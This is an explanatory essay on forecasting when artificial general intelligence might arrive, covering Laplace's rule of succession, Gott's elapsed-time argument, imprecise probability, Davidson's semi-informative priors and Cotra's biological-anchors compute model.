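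The length of a trial also affects the early forecasts. If each trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%. Trial length matters less as failures accumulate. If we count failures from 1956 to the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 12.3% with yearly trials and 12.5% with monthly ones.

The forecast still depends on the start date, so two people who both claim to know nothing about how close AGI is can get different answers only because they disagree about when people started trying. If attempts began in 1956, there were 70 failed years by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. If serious attempts began only in 2012, when a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest set off the boom in deep learning, there were 14 failed years, and the chance is 10/25,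 or 40%. The median date moves from 2097 to 2041.

Davidson tested this with his forecast for 2036. Counting trials from the industrial revolution in 1800 lowered it from 20% to 7%, and counting from 2000 raised it to 43%. Counting each year of work by one researcher as a trial, rather than each calendar year, raised it to 71%. This last figure is so high because the number of AI researchers has grown fast. For the rule to give 71%, the 16 years to 2036 would have to contain about two and a half times as much research as all the years before them.

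A less obvious assumption is that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that p is exactly 0 is zero, so "never" gets no probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes an alternative, named after the biologist, that also gives some probability to a universal law, which here would be that no year of research ever produces AGI.

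Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave this law a 50% chance and used Laplace's prior for the other 50%. Seventy failures in a row are certain under the law but have only a 1 in 71 chance under Laplace's prior. By the end of 2026, the odds are 71 to 1 in favour of the law, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is below 0.2%. Even if the forecaster had given "never" just a 10% chance in 1956, its probability would have risen to 89%, and the ten-year forecast would be 1.4% instead of the 12% from Laplace's prior alone.

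This shows how fragile the 12% is. Allowing a modest chance that AGI never comes, as any complete timeline distribution should, cuts it to about a ninth of its value. The result is still a poor argument that AGI is impossible, since "never" does so well only because the alternative distribution had 91% of its probability on the first decade, when AGI did not arrive.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

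The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at almost the same formula without imagining any trials. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes his account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the wall's existence. The wall would last another three times its present age if he was at the beginning of that middle half, and another third of its present age if he was at the end. He concluded with 50% confidence that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

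To be 95% confident, Gott uses a wider range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. He introduced this version in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), where he estimated that the human species would last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports several tests of the rule. In one, he applied it to the 313 world leaders in office on the day the 1993 paper came out. It was right about how much longer 295 of them would remain in office and wrong about 17, with one still undecided.

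For a 70-year-old search for AGI, the 95% range runs from autumn 2028 to the year 4756. Caves points out that such wide ranges are easy to get right, so a high success rate proves little. The rule also covers any kind of ending, including people giving up the search, just as a leader can leave office by losing an election or by dying.

In its general form, the rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will continue for at least Y times its present age. Ten years is one-seventh of the search's present age of 70 years, so the chance that it continues for at least ten more years is 7/8. The chance that it ends within ten years is therefore 12.5%, which is also what Laplace's rule gives when the trials are very short.

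Gott also derives his rule from a prior proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town boards tram number 100 and wants to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. Jeffreys gave each possible total n a prior probability proportional to 1/n, which makes a total between 10 and 100 as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. Seeing tram 100 rules out any total below 100. The more trams the town has, the less likely the traveller was to board that particular one. Updating the prior on this observation gives a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. Gott treats the present age of the wall like the number on the tram.

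(A different formula, also called the Jeffreys prior, applies to an unknown chance such as Laplace's p. It gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1, on the grounds that many things are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. With this prior, Davidson's 20% for 2036 becomes 11%, and the 12% for the ten years after 2026 becomes about 6%.)

Caves thinks Gott misused the idea that his visit was nothing special. A visitor who comes across the wall without knowing its age can treat the visit as equally likely to fall at any point in the wall's lifetime. But Gott knew the wall was eight years old, which told him only that its total lifetime was at least eight years. He should otherwise have kept his existing expectations. Caves gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, who by Gott's rule has a one in three chance of living past 150. In a sequel with the same main title,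 *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he concludes that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately.

Caves says Gott's numbers would be reasonable only if the forecaster had no idea of any typical time scale for the thing in question and had started with a prior in which the chance of lasting longer than a time T is proportional to 1/T. Laplace's prior gives almost the same chances, since its chance of N failures in a row is 1/(N + 1), so Caves's objection applies to Laplace's rule as well. We reject Gott's forecast for the woman because we know roughly how long people live. Forecasters disagree largely about whether anyone knows roughly how long it takes to build AGI, and those who think they can estimate the computing power it needs have a reason to reject the 12%.

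### The same ignorance described in different ways

A forecaster could also ignore the past and spread probability over the remaining wait. If the wait is at most 100 years, an even spread gives a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives in the first ten years.

Someone who doesn't know whether to think in years or in decades might prefer a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. It is the tram problem's 1/n prior, with a limit at each end. For waits between 1 and 100 years, the range from 1 to 10 gets the same probability as the range from 10 to 100, so there is a 50% chance of arrival within ten years.

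Or the forecaster could think about speed. Suppose AI covers the remaining distance to human level at a constant rate between 1% and 100% a year. Any rate of at least 10% gets there within ten years. If all rates are equally likely, the chance of this is 90/99, or 91%.

| What the forecaster spreads probability evenly over | Chance within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years of waiting, from 0 to 100 | 10% | 50 years |
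| The logarithm of the wait, from 1 to 100 years | 50% | 10 years |
| The share of the remaining distance covered each year, from 1% to 100% | 91% | 2 years |

The wait for human-level AI is 1 divided by the speed of progress, so anyone who knows nothing about one knows nothing about the other. Yet spreading probability evenly over possible waits makes its arrival within ten years unlikely, while spreading it evenly over possible speeds makes that nearly certain.

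Joseph Bertrand illustrated this problem in 1888 by asking for the chance that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on its edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the edge, the answer is 1/3. If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value up to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people conclude the question is incomplete unless it specifies how to draw the chord.

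The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought Bertrand's question could be answered as it stands. His approach, explained in the blog post *What makes a probability question well defined part ii*, was to look at what the question leaves out. Bertrand gave neither the size of the circle nor its position, so the answer should not depend on either. Jaynes found that only 1/2 meets this requirement.

His approach also gives the best argument for the log-uniform prior. A forecaster with no idea of the time scale should have the same prior whether the unit is a day or a century, and Caves recounts Jaynes's proof that only a prior proportional to 1/T has this property. The log-uniform prior is also consistent between waits and speeds. Applied to speeds from 1% to 100% a year, it gives a 50% chance of arrival within ten years, the same as when it is applied to waits from 1 to 100 years.

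But the 1/T prior needs lower and upper limits, because without them its total probability is infinite. With limits of 1 and 100 years, the chance of arrival within ten years is 50%. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 years lowers that chance to 33%, while keeping it at 100 years and reducing the lower limit to a month raises the chance to 68%. Someone who can say that the wait is between 1 and 100 years already knows something about the time scale, and most of the forecast comes from that knowledge.

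Keynes responded to such paradoxes by allowing the principle of indifference only where there are finitely many alternatives and none can be divided into further alternatives of the same kind. Any stretch of time can be divided into shorter stretches, so by this standard the principle doesn't apply to arrival dates. Keynes also believed that some probabilities have no numerical value.

### A set of distributions instead of one

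Philosophers who share Keynes's doubts have developed theories of imprecise probability, which represent a person's beliefs as a set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. Someone who can't choose between the start dates of 1956 and 2012 could put one forecaster for each date on the committee and say the chance of AGI within ten years is 12% to 40%.

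One argument for representing ignorance with a set of distributions comes from the conflict between priors over waits and priors over speeds. The philosopher Jake Chandler considers a person who has suspended judgement about some quantity X. This person should treat equally wide ranges of X alike, and should also have suspended judgement about 1/X, which describes the same thing. No single distribution can treat equally wide ranges alike for both quantities, but the set of all possible distributions can, because it favours no range of either.

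Another argument is that a single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. A coin that has landed heads about 50 times in 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed both get a 50% chance of heads, but many people would rather bet on the first. Daniel Ellsberg described a similar case, an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red. No single distribution justifies both, but a set of distributions can, if the person prefers known odds to unknown ones.

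Imprecise probability can make it impossible to learn from evidence. Imagine a committee with a member for every probability from 0% to 100% that AGI will arrive within ten years. The committee then sees evidence that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive in that time as if it won't. The member who started at 50% moves to 75%, but the members at 0% and 100% don't move, and the rest still cover everything in between. The committee's range is still 0% to 100%, and no ordinary evidence will ever narrow it.

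A smaller committee can learn. If another ten years pass without AGI, the forecaster who counts from 1956 will give 11% for the following decade and the one who counts from 2012 will give 29%, so the range will narrow from 12–40% to 11–29%. But a committee broad enough to assume nothing can't learn, so someone had to choose those two members, and that is the same kind of choice that made the single priors suspect. The statistician Peter Walley, a leading advocate of imprecise probability, accepts that total ignorance is of little practical use as a starting point. He recommends priors that come close to it and make only minimal claims.

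Learning can also make a definite belief vague. The philosopher Roger White imagines a claim that you know nothing about. Somebody who knows whether it is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. They then cover the heads and tails markings and toss the coin, which lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so heads is now exactly as likely as the claim. If your probability for the claim ranges from 0% to 100%, your probability for heads does too, although it was 50% before you saw the coin land and you seem to have learned nothing useful. Defenders of vague probabilities reply that people with different opinions about the claim would reasonably end up disagreeing about the coin.

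Imprecise probabilities also raise a more practical problem, because they can seem to permit bad choices. Adam Elga imagines a person who is offered two bets, one after the other. Adapted to AI, the first bet loses $10 if AGI arrives within ten years and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if AGI arrives within ten years and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But for someone whose probability ranges from 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of $15, so refusing each one seems acceptable. Elga argued that every sensible rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities allows a person to refuse both. He later acknowledged that some rules forbid it, after other philosophers pointed them out, although those rules lead to odd choices in other cases.

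Supporters of precise probabilities can reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence would change each probability. By Laplace's rule, a single toss that lands heads moves the untried coin from 50% to 67%, but moves the coin with 50 heads in a hundred tosses only to 50.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this captures the difference in evidence, but objects that it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin. A committed defender can reply that the preference is a mistake, because a single bet at the same odds has the same expected winnings with either coin.

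Defenders of precise priors can also deny that the choice of description is arbitrary. Jon Williamson, who defends precise probabilities, argues that the language we choose to describe a problem expresses some of our evidence about it. A forecaster who has seen that some technologies take a few years and others take centuries has a reason to use a log-uniform prior. This is a good defence of precise priors, but a prior chosen for that reason no longer expresses ignorance.

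The strongest practical argument for a precise probability is that people have to act. Suppose a foundation should fund a safety project only if AGI has at least a 25% chance of arriving within ten years. If a start date of 1956 gives 12% and a start date of 2012 gives 40%, that range leaves the question open, and putting off the decision amounts to not funding the project. A forecaster who gives the two dates equal weight gets 26% and can recommend funding it. With 60% of the weight on 1956, the answer is 23% and the foundation should not fund it. A precise probability makes the decision possible, but the decision depends on how the two dates are weighted, and indifference gives no good reason to prefer equal weights to 60–40.

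## Adding reference classes to the prior

To fix Laplace's rule, Davidson kept its arithmetic but replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year with a figure based on reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses those cases and the effort going into AI research, but no detailed view of how AI works.

### The four inputs

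Laplace's rule is one setting of a more general formula, which needs four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success that a forecaster gives to the first unit of research effort, before seeing any failures. In Laplace's rule it is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the forecaster sticks to f as failures accumulate. It treats the prior as a record of imaginary trials, a fraction f of which succeeded. If f is 1/300, one virtual success means a record of one success and 299 failures. Ten virtual successes mean 10 and 2,990, and a few dozen real failures hardly change so long a record.
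- The start date is the point from which failures count.
- The trial definition fixes what one attempt is, such as a calendar year or a given increase in research.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(1/f + n/v). With f = 1/2 and v = 1, this gives Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2).

Davidson's central version with calendar years uses f = 1/300, v = 1 and a start date of 1956. Seen from the end of 2020, it works like this:

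1. There have been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364.
2. The chance that 2021 fails is 363/364. If it does, the chance that 2022 fails is 364/365, and so on up to 378/379 for 2036.
3. Multiplying these fractions together cancels everything except 363/379, the chance of 16 more failures. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures and ten years remain. The chance of ten more failures is 369/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. Almost all of the drop comes from having fewer years left. The chance of AGI within the *next ten years* was 2.7% at the end of 2020 and is 2.6% at the end of 2026.

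When the first-trial probability is low, failure is only weak evidence. Seventy failed years lower Laplace's annual chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but they lower a first-trial probability of 1/300 only to 1/370. This weakens the familiar argument that AGI must be far off because people have been trying for so long. In this model, anyone who gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next decade must have thought in 1956 that it would probably take more than 900 years.

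A low f also makes the start date matter less. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raises the forecast for 2036 from 7% to 43%. With f = 1/300, the same move raises it from 3% to 4.8%. Davidson also tried a start date of 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year equally gives 0.2%, but technology changed far more slowly in ancient times, so he also weighted years by technological progress, using French income per head as a rough measure. The years before 1956 then counted as 139 trials, and the forecast was 3.1%.

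He judged values for the number of virtual successes, v, by whether the updates they produced seemed reasonable. Suppose the annual chance f starts at 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, which is about what one would expect. With v = 0.1 the annual chance falls to 1/600, which he thought was far too large a change, and with v = 10 it barely moves, to 1/105. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. At f = 1/300 the choice within that range matters little, since going from 0.5 to 1 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his report, pointed out that the more the past cases in a reference class differ in difficulty, the fewer virtual successes a forecaster should use.

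### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability does most of the work, and Davidson drew on four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
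| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 and that could transform society | Ten such efforts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About a 1 in 170 chance that an open conjecture falls in the next year | About 1/170 | Least |

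The conjectures have the best data, collected by AI Impacts, but resemble AGI the least. He combined the four reference classes by judgment instead of by formula, and arrived at a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | By 2036, seen from 2020 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
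| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Using even the class Davidson trusted most takes considerable judgment. With one virtual success, a median of 75 years corresponds to f = 1/76, which would give a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. But all 11 projects on the list succeeded, and the list leaves out comparable projects that failed. Davidson lowered his estimate to account for this, and the size of that reduction was a judgment call.

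At f = 1/300, only 20% of projects should succeed within 75 years. About half of the 11 did, and five or six successes would be 20% of about 27 projects. So 1/300 is right if the list omits about 16 comparable projects that had not succeeded after 75 years. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4% to 7% if the list omits only five such projects, and falls to 2% if it omits fifty. Nobody has counted these projects, and it isn't obvious which ones would qualify.

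Reviewers suggested other classes. One consists of very hard ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only flying to the moon has been achieved, and it took thousands of years. Another class covers how long technologies took to go from first idea to working version. Computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight took more than two thousand years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers.

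There are reasons to put AGI with the 11 successes rather than with teleportation. Most relevant experts think it is possible in principle, the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, and well-funded organisations are trying to build it. These are evidence that AGI is feasible, but much weaker evidence about whether to expect it to take fifty years or five hundred.

### Counting researchers and computation

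Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so Davidson also tried defining trials by research effort. In this version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. If the field grows at a steady percentage rate, every calendar year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

He derived the new first-trial probability from the old one. The number of US researchers across all fields grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. He reasoned that if AI research had grown at that rate, counting researchers should give the same forecast as counting years. But judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers, AI research grew by about 11% a year, which produces about 2.5 times as many 1% increases. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become 159,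 the 16 years to 2036 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

The forecast doubles instead of growing 2.5-fold because past failures now count for more too. The forecast also depends on what growth rate is treated as typical. Some fields grew by as much as 8.6% a year, and if that rate is treated as typical, the forecast is only 5%.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This amount grows much faster than the number of researchers, because computing gets cheaper while companies spend more on it. In 2021 Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million, for OpenAI's GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. Together, these changes would produce a great many trials in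 16 years.

Setting a first-trial probability for computation took more guesswork. In one method, he assumed that doubling all past research was equivalent to about five doublings of computation. Others used rough estimates of the computation done by a human brain up to age 30, or by animal nervous systems over all of evolution. His four methods gave between 11% and 22% for 2036, and he settled on 15%. Two of them count failures only from the point at which developers could afford to run something like a human brain for two weeks. AI systems passed that point shortly before 2020, so these two methods leave out almost all the failures since 1956. The higher figure therefore comes partly from fast growth in computing and partly from leaving out those failures.

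### Combining the versions

To get an overall forecast, Davidson assigned weights as of 1956 to each version and to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He also made low and high estimates by shifting several inputs in the same direction at once.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, in calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on a late start | 20% on 1956, 80% on a late start |
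| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central figure is roughly 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or 8.1%. The exact calculation also updates the weights because AGI didn't arrive before 2020. Versions that gave it a good chance of arriving by then lose weight, and the possibility that AGI is impossible gains some. This lowers the answer to 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%.

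Giving some weight to "never" distorts the forecast far less here than under Laplace's rule. Under that rule, an initial 10% grew to 89% by the end of 2026. In the calendar-year version with f = 1/300, the same 10% grows only to 12%, because seventy failures in a row had an 81% chance of happening even if "never" is false.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, gives more points on the central curve, which reaches 10% in about 2044 and 11% by 2050, and is still far below 50% in 2100. Its 80% interval has no upper end, because AGI may be impossible. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026 gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, using a somewhat different definition of AGI.

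Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Another year without AGI in 2026 lowers it a little more.

### Whether research is a run of trials

The framework treats every trial as having the same unknown chance of success. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on a copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that no invention works this way. The reader argued that the earliest attempts have practically no chance, and that later ones do little better until the prerequisites are in place, after which success soon becomes almost inevitable.

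Another reader answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments. Carbonised cotton worked, and it would have worked if he had tried it first. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last stage of a much longer effort. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb even if they had tried for hundreds of years. By the early nineteenth century, inventors were already making expensive, short-lived electric lights, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about forty years before Edison's.

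The critic's account of the history is more convincing, but a forecaster's probabilities can be smooth even if the real chance jumps. Suppose AGI is impossible until some particular year and certain soon afterwards. Someone who doesn't know which year still has to spread probability over many years, and the result can look much like a semi-informative prior. Davidson similarly replies that the talk of trials is a convenient way to generate a distribution over arrival dates. He argues that any other reasonable distribution based on the same view of AGI's difficulty would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

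He checked this with models in which AGI needs several independent achievements. These models give AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first years, as the critic wanted. But if the chance within the first 100 years stays at 25%, the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones, so the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

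This result depends on not knowing how many achievements are missing. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 knew that three were missing, that people had been attempting each since 1956, and that the three were independent. Even if each had Laplace's generous 20% chance of success by 2036, the chance of getting all three would be 0.8%. Someone who thought only one easy step remained would give a much higher figure than 4%. So the framework works well only when a forecaster knows nothing about the remaining steps.

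The same critic thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial". The chance that AGI would arrive in 1957 is a strange basis for a forecast, but Davidson mostly works backwards. He estimates how likely a field like AI is to succeed within 50 or 100 years, then finds the f that gives this probability. A 25% chance within a century requires f = 1/300 if trials are years and about 1/3600 if they are months, and both give a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The name "first-trial probability" is misleading, though. Epoch AI reports it as 4%, which is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make that chance 15%.

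### How far to trust the inputs

Davidson calls his arguments from reference classes fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably choose values three times higher or lower. He also suggests testing the method on what people in 1920 expected to be the big developments of the century, to see how often it would have been right, but he did not carry out this test. Without a test like this, it is hard to know whether events to which the method assigns a probability of 8% happen about 8% of the time.

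The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. Some assumptions in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* are easy to miss. One method assumes that one doubling of research is worth five doublings of computation. If it is worth only one, and spending reaches $100 billion, the method's forecast for 2036 rises from 13% to 22%.

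Another academic reviewer objected to ending up with a single probability. He doubted that anyone could list every relevant factor, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country attacking a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. He preferred to keep a set of distributions, each with a weight, and to choose whatever action keeps the worst weighted regret small. Regret here means the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved.

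Davidson replied with an example in which the two approaches conflict. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, one puts AGI near and four put it far away. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, so a person who maximises expected value does not invest. A person who minimises the worst regret does invest, because investing risks a regret of only 1 if AGI is far away, while not investing risks a regret of 2 if it is near. Davidson accepted that averaging the distributions suits only people who maximise expected value, and said he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis.

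### What the prior leaves out

Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether AGI has arrived, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson admits that the estimates based on brains and evolution do not strictly keep to this limit. Otherwise, the prior leaves out expert surveys, trends in AI's abilities and any estimate of how far the field has come.

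He left this out deliberately because he meant the result as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence. He thought surveys, for example, should raise the forecast for the coming decades. But a yes-or-no record of success becomes less useful as AI gets closer to the threshold. The calculation counts 2021 through 2026 only as six failures, whatever AI achieved in those years.

The calendar-year version now gives AGI a 2.6% chance of arriving by 2036, or odds of about 1 to 37. By Bayes's theorem, to raise that chance to 50%, the missing evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Three independent results would be enough if each were a little over three times as likely.

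Recent evidence could plausibly be that strong. Under this prior, AGI is most likely more than a century away, and if so, it would be surprising to see AI prove famous conjectures and speed up AI research in 2026. It would be less surprising if mathematics and programming are unusually easy to automate and the rest of human work is still far from being automated. The two achievements also probably share a cause, so multiplying the strengths of the evidence they provide would count some progress twice.

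The choice of reference class still matters after such an update. Given evidence of the same strength, 37 to 1, a forecaster who started with f = 1/1000 ends up with a 26% chance of AGI by 2036, and one who started with f = 1/100 ends up with 69%.

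## Forecasts from computing power

Davidson's prior used computation only to count attempts. Other forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and project how much developers will be able to afford each year. They then forecast that human-level AI will arrive when developers can afford the required amount.

Forecasters measure the computation used to train a model in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10^23 FLOPs. Because developers find better training methods that get the same result from fewer operations, forecasters track effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since some base year. A model trained with 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, using algorithms ten times as efficient, has 1,000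 times GPT-3's effective compute.

### How an uncertain requirement becomes an uncertain date

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and human-level AI needs R times as much as developers have now. The wait is then log R / log g years. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, every factor of ten in R adds one year.

A forecaster who thinks R lies between 10 and 10^11 is unsure of the requirement by a factor of ten billion. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that still puts the date between one and eleven years away. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, the possible dates span 18 years, and if it only doubles each year, they span 33.

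The growth rate also determines how likely an early date is. A forecaster can apply the log-uniform prior to computation instead of time by spreading probability evenly over the ten orders of magnitude. The chance that developers reach the requirement within six years is then 50% with tenfold growth and 8% with doubling.

Growth may also slow along the way. If effective compute grows tenfold a year at first and then only doubles each year, developers cover the first three of the ten orders of magnitude in three years and need another 23 years for the remaining seven. Spreading probability evenly over the ten orders of magnitude then produces a cluster of early dates with a long right tail. The AI Futures Project describes the same effect in its model, where growth is slower when AI arrives late, which widens the distribution.

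### The biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known forecast of this kind, for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. She asked when developers would be able to afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate the computation that had gone into producing a brain.

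She arrived at six anchors. The weights below are hers, and the median requirements come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Comparable to what one brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that learns from stretches of experience lasting up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
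| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but with stretches of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but with stretches of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
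| None of these | More than evolution | | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time, only ten times what training GPT-3 used. She raised this estimate by a factor of 1,000 and still found it implausible, because AI systems need many more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill.

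Most of the computation counted in the evolution anchor comes from worm-like creatures. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or about 10^41 FLOP over roughly a billion years.

The three horizon anchors use a formula:

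Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, which she set at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which she estimated at 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. Since α is about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

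H is the horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months for learning how to master unfamiliar skills. Multiplying H by a thousand multiplies the computing requirement by a thousand, which is why the three versions are so far apart. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

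She then adjusted for nobody having yet built a transformative model. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, and companies could easily have paid for more. She ruled out amounts below that level and reduced the probability of amounts from there up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and hardly changed the higher-compute anchors.

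### When developers could afford it

According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, until it was a million times lower. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Together, these three trends make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, so growing by ten orders of magnitude would take about 25 years.

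The model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of being affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The 80% interval ran from 2031 to some date after 2100, partly because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than evolution did.

She did not regard this as a complete forecast. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because a lab that could pay for the computation might still lack the data or face delays from testing and regulation. She thought its probabilities for the 2070s were too low, because somebody would probably have found a different approach by then.

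In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think that a lower bar, AI able to automate most AI research, would be enough. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. With 2.5-fold growth a year, correcting that error moves the forecast only two and a half years earlier.

### Whether biology constrains AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, rejected the whole approach in 2021. His central claim is that evolution, brains and engineers use computation in different ways, so we can't infer how much one of them will need from how much another needed. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, quotes the argument at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021).

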